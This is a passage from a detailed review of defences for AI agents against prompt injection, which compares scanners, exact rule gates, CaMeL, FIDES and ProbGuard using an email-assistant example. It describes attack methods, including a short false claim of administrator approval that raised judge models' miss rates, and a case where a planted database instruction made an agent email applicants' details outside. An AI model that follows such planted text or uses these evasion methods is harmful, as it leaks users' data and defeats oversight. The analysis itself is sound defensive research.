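The last row of the table shows one way to reduce false alarms. Qwen3.5-9B checks every call, GPT-4o-mini reviews the ones it flags, and the software blocks a call only if both models flag it. On its own, Qwen3.5-9B blocked 34.1% of harmless calls. The pair blocked 1.9% and caught slightly fewer attacks. Two out of three alerts would still be false if 1% of calls were attacks.

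How much this matters depends on what happens after an alert. If the email assistant opens 50 messages a day, a 3% false-block rate means one or two false alarms daily. If the system silently discards those messages, the user could miss a genuine bill. If it asks her about each one, she will soon click "allow" out of habit. A warning like the one Anthropic's scanner adds makes a false alarm much less disruptive, but it gives weaker protection, because the model still reads the hostile text and may follow it.

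### When attackers adapt

The calculation above assumes that attackers don't change their text to avoid the detector. Adaptive attackers do change it, and they may be able to test different wordings privately. Llama Guard, for example, is an open-weight model, so anyone can run it and see which messages it flags.

Munirathinam summarises two studies of adaptive attacks on published defences. Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences against indirect injection that they tested, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues (2025) reported success rates above 90% against twelve defences. Both studies also tested defences other than detectors, so the rates are not specific to detectors.

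Munirathinam also attacked his own detector for reworded attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none after he rewrote them with knowledge of how it worked. In another test, his writing-style detector went from catching every attack to catching none, because the attacks were too short for it to analyse. His full set of detectors still caught all 20 of those short attacks. This supports using several different detectors, but the attacks targeted only one of them, and an attacker who knew about the full set would try to get past all of them at once.

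A single fixed change to an attack can make a model much more likely to miss it. Ray added the same short false claim of an administrator's approval to the 35 attacker goals from *AgentDojo* and gave them to 11 language models acting as judges. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the models. Gemma 2 9B went from missing 23% of the attacks to missing 80%. Results were inconclusive for the other three, including two Claude models whose miss rates fell slightly. Ray didn't tune the wording to any of the judges, so the experiment doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

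Ge wrote 30 new attacks to mislead the judges. GPT-4o-mini caught 50% of them, while Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each caught 63%. All three had caught at least 93% of the attacks in the main test. False claims of authority were again the most effective, and the judges caught only 30% to 50% of those.

Adaptation also makes the base-rate problem worse. If the detector in the earlier example caught only 50 of the 100 attacks, it would still raise 297 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 23% to 14%.

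### The case for scanning

Despite these failures, developers have good reasons to use scanners. Small ones are fast and need little computing power. Helff and colleagues' smaller LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on a single data-centre processor. Larger judges typically took about 0.5 to 2.2 seconds per call in Ge's tests, but limiting the length of one model's answers cut its time from 2 seconds to 0.3 with almost no loss of detection.

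A developer can also install a scanner in an afternoon, without first listing the agent's tools or deciding which payments it may make. The same scanner can protect an email assistant and a coding agent, while a policy written for one would be of little use to the other. Someone still has to choose the threshold and decide what happens to flagged messages, and a developer who skips this work relies on the scanner maker's definition of a violation.

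Scanners stop some attacks, as the separate detector did in the original *AgentDojo* tests. Those attacks weren't designed to avoid the detector, but many real attacks aren't tailored to a defence either, because the attackers send the same text to thousands of people and never learn which defence each of them uses.

The strongest reason to use a classifier is that some policies depend on the meaning of a text. One of Ray's example policies forbids an assistant from emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Ordinary software can check the recipient against the list, but it can't reliably tell whether a paragraph describes someone's illness or debts. In Ray's test on selected examples, a model with 7 billion parameters gave a randomly chosen forbidden email a higher risk score than a randomly chosen acceptable one about 98% of the time.

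The same ability helps against attacks that involve no tool call, such as the false telephone number for the bank. A classifier scanning the reply could detect text urging the user to call an unfamiliar number about her account, and withhold the reply until she has checked that number against the one on her bank card.

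## What rules can guarantee and what classifiers can only estimate

A limit on payments and a check for private information can both run just before the email assistant uses a tool, but a developer can guarantee much more about the payment limit. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a preprint from July 2026, Ray works out which policies software can enforce without error, and what a developer can still guarantee when a policy depends on a judgement that may be wrong.

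### Policies that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray's theory concerns a gate, software that receives each tool call before it runs and allows, blocks or replaces it. The gate keeps a record of the actions that have taken effect. It can't undo a sent email or a completed transfer, so it has to decide correctly before each call runs.

Exact enforcement has two requirements. The agent must never complete a violation, whatever calls it proposes, and the gate must never block or change anything while the agent complies with the policy. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocked everything would count as exact enforcement.

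Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements if and only if the policy satisfies two conditions:

1. Every violation happens at a definite point, and nothing that follows can put it right.
2. The gate can work out from its record whether the next action would reach that point.

In symbols, let *P* be the set of action sequences that the policy allows. The first condition is that for every sequence *w* outside *P* there is a number *n* such that

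*w*₁…*w*ₙ*y* ∉ *P* for every continuation *y*.

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property. Ray's gate has a finite set of internal states, some stored values and some counters. The second condition is that this memory is enough to recognise every sequence that has not yet broken the policy.

Ray's own example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies:

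- The total transferred to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a cap.
- After the user revokes access, the assistant must send nothing further.
- The assistant must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.

A gate can enforce the cap by keeping a running total for each recipient and day. When the agent proposes to transfer an amount *v* to someone who has already received *s* that day, the gate blocks the call if *s* + *v* is more than the cap. Otherwise it allows the call and adds *v* to the total. With a cap of £200, a £60 payment to the electricity company goes through and raises the company's total to £60. The gate would block a further £150 payment that day because it would bring the total to £210. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because a planted instruction could make the model supply a later date and so start a new total.

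Revocation is even simpler. The gate stores one yes-or-no value, changes it when the user revokes access, and from then on blocks every attempt to send.

Some reasonable policies fail the first condition, such as a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed. An unconfirmed payment might still be confirmed later, so no finite record can prove a violation. If the gate allows the payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that would have complied. An older theoretical device, the edit automaton, can enforce this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate that must decide at once cannot. A developer can often avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment, which a gate can enforce.

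Other policies require the gate to store more than a few totals. A developer might want to forbid any payment whose account number came from a stranger's email, even if the number passed through a saved note and a second agent. The gate would then have to record where each piece of information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a policy language that can express such chains and follow them from one agent to another.

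#### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the gate enforces the policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. Under a £200 daily cap, an attacker with a forged bill can still collect £200 a day, or more if he has several accounts. Ray also assumes that the gate receives correct answers to the factual questions in the policy, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list.

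Software can catch only some mistakes in a policy before anyone uses it. Ray considers a simple question a developer might ask, whether a set of rules can ever block anything. If the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up, and rules can test whether a counter is at zero, no program can answer this question for every set of rules. Such rules can imitate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A program can always answer the question if counters can only increase and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number. The spending cap and the revocation rule can both be written in this restricted language.

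Even there, the check finds only rules that never take effect. It would not detect GuardAgent's misprinted flight rule, which blocks vaccinated travellers, because that rule does take effect.

The software that applies the rules can also contain bugs, like the one that made ScopeGate accept a payment of "not a number". *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail whose developers proved that its procedure for admitting calls matches the formal meaning of its rules. When a call breaks a rule, LEANGUARD reports the broken rule to the agent and searches for a corrected call that it can prove acceptable. In Ray's theory, replacing calls doesn't make more policies enforceable, but it can make enforcement less burdensome for the user.

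### Policies that need a judge

The third policy depends on the meaning of the email's text, so a gate can check the recipient exactly but not the contents. Ray's gate therefore uses a judge, usually a language model, to score each email's risk, and blocks any email that scores at or above a threshold.

For any judge, there is a lowest possible false-block rate at each miss rate *β*, which Ray writes as roc(*β*). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no way of using the same scores can get below this limit. To reduce both kinds of error, a developer has to find a better judge or give the judge more information.

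Ray advises developers to state the pair of error rates they need. A developer who can accept 5% misses and 10% false blocks needs a judge with roc(0.05) ≤ 0.10. An overall accuracy score isn't enough to tell whether a judge meets this requirement, because two judges with the same score can differ a good deal at the low miss rates that matter for security.

#### Many chances to miss

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task. If the judge misses each violation with probability *β*, independently of the others, and all *H* steps are violations, the chance that at least one gets through is

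1 − (1 − *β*)^*H*.

If a judge misses 5% of violating steps, and its misses are independent, the chance that it lets through at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

This example is close to a worst case because every step is a violation. If only a share *q* of the steps are violations, at random, *qβ* replaces *β* in the formula. With one violating step in 20 on average, the chance of at least one missed violation falls from 64% to about 5%. The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, as Ray clearly states. A judge that misses one disguised request for a tax return may miss every similar request and catch everything else. The chance of at least one miss across the 20 violations would be only 5% if the errors always occurred together, and 100% if they never did. The 64% should not be taken as a forecast for any real agent.

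False blocks accumulate in the same way. If the gate wrongly blocks 3% of harmless steps, and errors are again independent, it has a 46% chance of interrupting an agent at least once in 20 harmless steps.

#### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer can get a weaker kind of guarantee by setting the threshold from examples. Ray uses a method called conformal risk control. The developer collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them, and chooses *δ*, the acceptable chance that a task will include a missed violation. The threshold is then the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores, where

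*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)*δ*/*H*⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is zero, the gate blocks everything.

The guarantee holds on average, and only if future violations resemble the collected ones. It doesn't require errors to be independent. For a 5% risk over 20 steps, *k* reaches 1 only when the developer has collected at least 399 violations. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks removes the division by *H* and needs far fewer examples, but future tasks must then resemble the recorded ones.

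Attackers have an incentive to produce violations that don't resemble the examples. Suppose an attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by at most *η* by changing the text it reads. Ray shows that the risk for the whole task can then be as high as *δ* + *Hη*, capped at 100%. Over 20 steps, an increase of one percentage point per step could turn a 5% risk into 25%. The developer can compensate with a stricter threshold, but only with proof that *η* is smaller than *δ*/*H*, which is a quarter of a percentage point in this example. The short false claim of approval in Ray's earlier experiment raised the miss rate of eight judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. That experiment used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't measure *η* directly, but it makes such a proof seem very unlikely for those judges.

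The same false claim has no effect on the spending cap, because the gate adds up amounts and never reads the surrounding text.

### Twenty-three judges

Ray tested how well 23 judges, from small open-weight models to large commercial ones, separate attacks from ordinary requests. Each judge scored the risk of the same 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals from *AgentDojo* used in the Llama Guard 3 test. For a randomly chosen attacker goal and user task, the weakest judge scored the attacker's goal as riskier about 66% of the time and the strongest about 86%. Random guessing would get 50%.

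Larger models were not consistently better judges. Gemma 2 9B scored 81%, and none of the other 22 judges beat it by more than chance could explain. With only 35 attacker goals, the test could typically detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more, so some judges may still have been better than others.

The thresholds Ray set from these examples were more discouraging. With a target of at most 5% misses, all 23 judges blocked everything, because Ray used half of the examples to set each threshold, which left only 17 or 18 violations, too few for *k* to reach 1. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of the attacker goals but blocked 78% of the user tasks. Ray tried four targets for each judge, 92 combinations in all. In 24 of these the judge blocked everything, and in 26 the test gave reasonable statistical assurance that the judge met its target. In the other 42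 the measured miss rate was within the target, but the true rate could have been above it.

A model with 7 billion parameters did much better on the 60 tool calls that Ray selected. With a 10% target, it missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of harmless calls. The selected calls contained recipients, amounts and other details that the bare *AgentDojo* instructions lacked, so the results for the 23 judges probably understate what a judge with full context could do. However, none of these attackers was trying to deceive the judge.

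### When blocking changes what the agent does

Testing a judge on a fixed list leaves out how the agent reacts to a block. Ray imagines two agents that behave identically without a gate and whose actions get identical scores from the judge. When the gate blocks a call, one agent stops, while the other may try a new violation. The second agent needs more supervision, but one couldn't learn this from any record of its behaviour without a gate.

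Ray therefore ran a complete agent on *AgentDojo*, with 949 cases in each condition. (The newer version of the test has more office cases than the original.) The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. A second model scored each tool call, and the gate dropped calls that scored too high. These are the results with a judge of 3 billion parameters:

| Environment | Cases | Attack success without and with the gate | Task success without and with the gate | Calls blocked |
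|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 8.3%, 0% | 38.2%, 37.5% | 91% |
| Messaging | 105 | 23.8%, 2.9% | 21.9%, 16.2% | 60% |
| Travel | 140 | 5.7%, 0.7% | 10.7%, 6.4% | 62% |
| Office | 560 | 0%, 0% | 26.4%, 16.3% | 85% |
| All | 949 | 4.7%, 0.4% | 25.4%, 18.0% | 78% |

Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, a drop far too large to be chance. But the gate blocked 78% of all calls to achieve this, and few people would keep an assistant that worked this way. The waste is clearest in the office cases, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate reduced the share of completed tasks by more than a third. In the banking cases, oddly, task success hardly changed although the gate blocked nine calls in ten. Perhaps the agent kept repeating blocked calls, which would inflate that percentage.

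A judge with 7 billion parameters and a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls. Attack success fell to 3.2%, a difference that chance could explain, and task success was 24.3%. In Ray's paired test, this judge was much better at using the source of an instruction than the smaller judge, which usually gave both versions the same score. The smaller judge's success here therefore seems to come more from blocking so many calls than from recognising attacks.

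Ray then reran the 389 cases outside the office environment to compare each with and without a gate. With the smaller judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. A blocked agent sometimes took a different path and fell for an attack it had avoided without the gate.

The agent in these experiments completed only a quarter of its tasks even without interference, and it was less vulnerable to injection than stronger agents tend to be. Ray used one style of attack and a few thresholds, so another threshold or a better judge might offer a more acceptable balance. The theorems about rules rest on proofs. Ray didn't run a gate with exact rules in this test, so the 949 cases don't measure how much work a spending cap would interrupt.

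Studies differ on how blocking unsafe actions affects task success. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review a study of agents that handle customer transactions in a test called τ-Bench. A safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than one in twenty tasks correctly without breaking a safety rule. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that it rests on a single study. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that on a different test, gates with fixed rules raised task success because they blocked changes that would have ruined the task unnoticed.

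### Does the survey's division hold?

Chhabra and colleagues' distinction between governance-centric and signal-centric enforcement is similar to the distinction between exact rules and fallible judges, but the two don't match exactly. Several designs therefore fall into a category that readers might not expect.

Their labels "runtime" and "non-runtime" are the easiest to drop, since scanners also work while the agent is running. Kang and Li's R²-Guard paper places Llama Guard and similar classifiers in the inference phase, when a model is in use, and contrasts them with safety measures taken during training.

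#### R²-Guard and ShieldAgent

Chhabra and colleagues classify R²-Guard as governance-centric because it applies logical rules. But those rules connect categories of harmful text, and R²-Guard's only input is the text that enters or leaves a language model.

The survey's table of seven protections supports moving R²-Guard into the same group as Llama Guard. Their entries match except that R²-Guard also keeps an audit trail. Both are listed as checking inputs but not guarding tool calls. GuardAgent, AgentSpec and ShieldAgent are listed as guarding tool calls but not checking inputs. The table lists a policy engine for all five designs, so having an explicit policy doesn't distinguish the two groups.

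ShieldAgent inspects actions, so it fits the survey's definition of governance. But it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that Ray proves, because it weighs rules against each other and allows an action when the resulting probabilities favour it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* points to another source of error. Some of the facts that ShieldAgent's rules depend on come from a language model's answers rather than from ordinary code.

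Only one of the survey's four governance-centric examples, AgentSpec, clearly counts as an exact gate in Ray's classification, and only when software can reliably check its conditions. Ray treats ShieldAgent as a fallible judge, and GuardAgent as a gate whose checking program may be wrong because a model writes it. For most of the category, then, buyers can't take "governance-centric" to mean "guaranteed".

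#### Pro2Guard

Pro2Guard, now called ProbGuard, intervenes before a violation is imminent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that takes effect at the tenth minute may be too late if the robot is at the front door with a parcel.

The developer first records the agent at work and reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moves from one state to another. In the kitchen example, the robot went from "stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 recorded moves from that state, which gives a probability of about 17%. To avoid treating a rare move as impossible, the full method adds one to the count of every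 move that makes sense:

*P*(*s*′ | *s*) = (*n*(*s*, *s*′) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*(*s*)),

where *n*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of recorded moves from *s* to *s*′, *n*(*s*) is the number of all moves from *s*, and *k*(*s*) is the number of states that could sensibly follow *s*.

These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. While the agent works, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and it intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the robot plans to leave the kitchen and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, ProbGuard intervenes when the threshold is 0.9. In the version for LangChain, it adds a warning to the model's text that names the rule and the risky step. It doesn't block anything, so the model may proceed despite the warning.

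In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed about 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. ProbGuard was also tested in a driving simulator, on software that isn't based on a language model. It gave a warning before every violation in the seven reported scenarios, but at the two lower thresholds one warning came only a hundredth of a second ahead. The developers deliberately learned each driving model from only 30 recordings, far fewer than their mathematical guarantee of accuracy requires.

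For the email assistant, the facts might be whether it has read a stranger's message, whether it has opened a private document and whether it is writing to an unfamiliar address. A developer could then catch a dangerous combination early. But the recordings would come mostly from ordinary work, and an attacker can steer the assistant into sequences that ordinary work rarely produces. None of these tests included such an attacker.

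Chhabra and colleagues classify this system as detection and monitoring rather than either kind of enforcement. Yet the system checks the agent's behaviour against an explicit safety requirement inside the loop, which is how they define governance-centric enforcement. In their table, it has the same entries as GuardAgent and ShieldAgent, plus the ability to undo harm or recover from it. Dantas and colleagues classify it as enforcement, in a separate category for probabilistic monitoring.

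#### Three questions instead of two categories

Much of the confusion comes from using one pair of labels for several properties. It helps to ask separately what a design inspects, what decides whether to intervene, and when it acts:

| Design | What it inspects | What decides | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Actions and earlier steps | Written rules | Usually before an action |
| Progent | Tool calls | Written rules, often by a model | Before a call |
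| GuardAgent | Proposed actions and answers | A program that a model writes | Before an action or answer |
| ShieldAgent | Actions and earlier steps | Weighted rules, partly on a model's answers | Before an action |
| ProbGuard | The state of the agent and its surroundings | A probability learned from earlier runs | When a future violation seems likely |
| R²-Guard | Text | Classifiers joined by weighted rules | Before text goes in or out |
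| Llama Guard | Text | A classifier | Before text goes in or out |

A design can only stop attacks that are visible in what it inspects. R²-Guard can't stop a transfer to the wrong account, however good its logic is, because it never receives the transfer. The mechanism that makes the decision determines what kind of promise a developer can make. AgentSpec and ShieldAgent inspect much the same things, but only AgentSpec can enforce a spending cap exactly. Timing is a less useful distinction, since it mainly separates ProbGuard from the others.

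Even three questions omit what happens after a design detects a problem. The two versions of ProbGuard make the same prediction, but one advises the agent while the other stops it, and their results differ greatly.

Dantas and colleagues also use three questions, but they cover a wider field that includes work on writing and verifying specifications. They ask whether a study specifies, verifies or enforces a requirement, when any check takes place, and what formal method it is based on. They acknowledge that the answers tend to be related, since enforcement happens mostly at runtime. They also missed GuardAgent and ShieldAgent in their original search, so they have yet to try their scheme on two of the designs that are hard to place in the survey's division.

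The simple pair is still worth keeping, mainly because the answers go together. Tool calls have named fields with definite values, which suit written rules, while judging the meaning of free text usually requires a trained model, so most designs fall into one group or the other. The pair also matches a practical choice between writing a policy for one agent and installing a scanner that works with many. Someone choosing a first defence for the email assistant can understand that choice quickly, and a table with three or four dimensions would help little at that stage.

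The terms "governance-centric" and "signal-centric" work best if they refer only to what a design inspects, which is actions for the first and text for the second. R²-Guard then becomes signal-centric, ProbGuard becomes governance-centric, and the labels "runtime" and "non-runtime" are unnecessary. The other examples stay where Chhabra and colleagues put them. Whether a design can guarantee anything still depends on how it makes decisions. A gate on the assistant's transfers is exact if it adds up amounts, but it can be wrong if it uses a model to judge whether a payment looks suspicious.

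## Defences that the two-way split leaves out

A payment rule and an email scanner both have to recognise something wrong, in an action or in a text. The developer of the email assistant can also keep strangers' text away from the model that plans, choose a model trained to ignore planted instructions, limit what the assistant's programs can reach, or leave some decisions to the user. Other surveys give these options more space than Chhabra and colleagues do.

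### How other surveys divide defences

Kim and colleagues group defences into four families. Runtime protection watches an agent while it works, and secure design builds the agent so that certain attacks can't succeed. Identity and access management covers logins, permissions and passwords. Component hardening strengthens the model or its tools.

Wang and colleagues' survey of prompt injection sorts 41 defences by where they intervene. Of these, 18 work on text, 7 on the model, and 16 on the agent's actions and their effects, which the survey calls the execution level. Chu places 15 classes of defence on the same grid of layers and time scales as the attacks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* groups defences into six categories: filtering, architecture, runtime control, training, governance, and defences for multi-agent systems.

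| Survey | Main division | Where rules on actions fall | Where scanners fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Four families | Runtime protection, as output guardrails | Runtime protection, mostly as input guardrails |
| Wang and colleagues | Three levels | Execution level, as policy control | Text level, as detection filters |
| Chu | Fifteen classes on a grid | Tool execution layer, by its definition | The same layer, if they scan tool results |
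| *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* | Six categories | Runtime control, as policy engines | Input and output filtering |

Kim and colleagues put both of Chhabra and colleagues' kinds of enforcement in one family of defences. The two-way split barely covers the other three families. The surveys also use "governance" differently. The six-category scheme uses it for human approval and audit logs, and classes a policy engine, the core of governance-centric enforcement, as runtime control.

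Chhabra and colleagues also classify defences against prompt injection by whether each one acts on the agent, the user or the system. Human approval fits naturally into this second scheme but has no place in their division of enforcement.

Designs that separate an agent's parts are the hardest for the surveys to classify. Kim and colleagues list two of these, CaMeL and FIDES, under both runtime protection and secure design. Wang and colleagues list CaMeL under information-flow control in their table but discuss it under isolation in their text. Both placements are defensible because CaMeL combines two mechanisms.

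### Isolation: CaMeL

CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can request tool calls, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and other researchers proposed CaMeL in 2025, and their main addition was to have the privileged model write its plan as a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *ToolFence* (2026) both describe how it runs. For the electricity bill, it would work like this:

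1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing from her mailbox. It writes a short program that carries out the request.
2. A restricted interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the mailbox search returns the bill, the interpreter stores it in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
3. The program passes the bill to the quarantined model, which returns the amount and the account number in a fixed format.
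4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
bill    = search_mail("latest electricity bill")
details = ask_quarantined_model(bill, "amount, account")
receipt = transfer(details.amount, details.account)
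send_email(accountant, receipt)
```

Suppose the search also returns the attacker's notice about electricity prices, which hides an instruction to send him the tax return. Only the quarantined model reads the notice, and it can't search the mailbox or send anything. The program contains no line about a tax return, so the theft can't happen.

#### What the plan guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The agent's choice and order of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on trusted information, such as the user's request. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. For example, if the plan is to pay only bills under £200, the amount on a bill determines whether the agent pays it.

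*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a formal model of CaMeL with a noninterference theorem, which states conditions under which untrusted input cannot affect trusted results. In its example, an agent sends a message to an address that the quarantined model extracted from an email. An injected instruction can't change the message's subject or body, but the address came from the email, so it remains marked as untrusted.

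That mark matters when a bill is forged. The program above pays whatever account the quarantined model returns, so it would pay the attacker. The planted notice might also cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number for a genuine bill. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent either error, because the plan always included a transfer. A policy could prevent both by accepting account numbers only from the user's list of confirmed payees.

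CaMeL also rules out context-dependent tasks, such as doing whatever the accountant asks for in his last email, because the privileged model has to write the plan without reading the email. Wang and colleagues find that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed, including CaMeL, can't handle such tasks on their own.

#### Several agents

The guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2, and planted an instruction in the database. A coordinating agent then asked a database agent for information about job applicants and told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack.

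The coordinating agent's privileged model never read the planted text, but its program pasted the summary into the request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their multi-agent extension of *AgentDojo*, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL improved only slightly on CaMeL in each agent in this test, although the Slack case shows that the gap it addresses is real. Ilia Shumailov worked on both multi-CaMeL and the original CaMeL.

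#### The cost in completed tasks

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares several forms of isolation, including its own, on *AgentDojo*. AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent. Before the tool runs, the main agent declares which fields it will accept, such as a name and an email address, and the worker returns only those fields. Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, the main agent can choose its next step after seeing what the worker returns. The full version adds a model that reviews workers' tool calls if they could change something, and another that removes planted instructions when the reviewer refuses a call.

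| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| IsolateGPT | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |
| AgentSys, full version | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. AgentSys did not reduce task completion overall, but a field it accepts can contain free text, so an attacker's words can still reach the main agent.

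Wen and colleagues also show why it helps to keep tool results out of the main context. In four-step tasks without a defence, an injection succeeded 60.5% of the time when it arrived at the first step, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third. An early injection stays in the context, so the model reads it again before each later decision.

These results come from GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that may have struggled to write CaMeL's programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the performance penalty from multi-CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, and was modest for the strongest.

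More recent tests in *The Devil is in the Context* are less encouraging. On newly generated attack cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. It completed 90% with the PromptArmor filter, so most of the tasks were feasible. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so successful attacks would have fallen from seven to one. The agent used a recent model, so CaMeL's low completion rate here isn't due to an outdated one. The drop in task completion probably depends on how often a task requires the planner to read something before deciding what to do.

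CaMeL also takes longer to run. *ToolFence* found it significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust prompts.

### Information-flow control: FIDES

Information-flow control labels data by trust or secrecy and blocks flows that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft design called FIDES.

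Each piece of data in FIDES has a label for secrecy and another for trust. A secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then anything made from both *x* and *y* has the readers

*R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Suppose only the user and her accountant can read her tax return, and only the user and the electricity company can read her electricity bill. Then only the user can read a summary that draws on both. Trust works similarly, so a summary that draws on a stranger's email is untrusted even if its other sources are reliable.

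Applied strictly, these rules would soon stop the email assistant from working. Any text in a model's context may influence its next output, so after the assistant read one stranger's email, everything it proposed would count as untrusted. Kim and colleagues call this label creep.

FIDES limits label creep by hiding data from the planning model. If a tool result would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires a fact from the variable, a quarantined model extracts it in a fixed format. The label also records the format, so a policy can treat a number or a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, which could contain an instruction.

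#### The electricity bill

The assistant's search returns the genuine bill and the planted notice, both from outside senders, and FIDES hides them in variables. The planning model queries them for the amount due and receives the number 60. A policy might accept an untrusted amount of up to £200 but require a trusted payee. The assistant would then have to take the account number from the user's list of confirmed payees.

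If the planning model did read the notice in full, its context would become untrusted. The model might then follow the planted instruction and propose emailing the tax return, but the policy engine could refuse because the proposal came from an untrusted context. Unlike a classifier, the policy engine doesn't need to recognise the notice as an attack.

FIDES doesn't need a complete plan at the start, so it can do more kinds of work than a design that hides everything. Costa and colleagues make this precise. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent's tools contain data *d*. A task is data independent if a single sequence works for all possible data:

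⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*.

An agent that hides all tool results and can't inspect them can complete only data-independent tasks, such as archiving every message from before January. It can't pay a bill, because the amount is unknown until something reads the bill. Wang and colleagues count FIDES among the few defences that can handle tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

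#### Results and limits

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in *AgentDojo*, but practical attacks got through when its policy checks were switched off. When policies were enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent if both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without enforcement, it completed 6.3% fewer, because hiding and extracting data makes the work harder. The gain therefore seems to come from avoiding blocks that would stop the basic agent. These results date from May 2025, and both models are now old.

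The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not everything an observer could infer from its behaviour. If the assistant emailed a landlord only when the user's salary exceeded a certain amount, the email would reveal something about her salary even if it didn't mention it. Costa and colleagues consider the guarantee sufficient against most practical injections. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES offers no protection against a malicious tool description. FIDES also depends on correct labels. A bill sent from the electricity company's hacked account could be labelled as trusted even though the account number on it was false.

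MELON, another defence that Kim and colleagues place under information-flow control, infers whether tool results are influencing the agent without using labels. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, something in the tool results is probably directing it. MELON reduced attack success to 0.9% in Wen and colleagues' tests. On the newer cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, however, attacks succeeded 20% of the time with MELON and 17.5% of the time without any defence. Running the agent twice also nearly doubled the time per task in Wang and colleagues' tests.

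When Kim and colleagues examined six open-source coding and web agents in late 2025, none used information-flow control, and only two separated privileges between parts of the agent.

### Whether isolation and labels count as governance

One way to classify a defence is to remove its policy and see what protection remains. FIDES without its policy checks lets attacks through, because its labels block nothing unless a rule uses them. Information-flow control is therefore a strong form of governance-centric enforcement, because its rules can use information that the tool call doesn't contain, such as where an account number came from.

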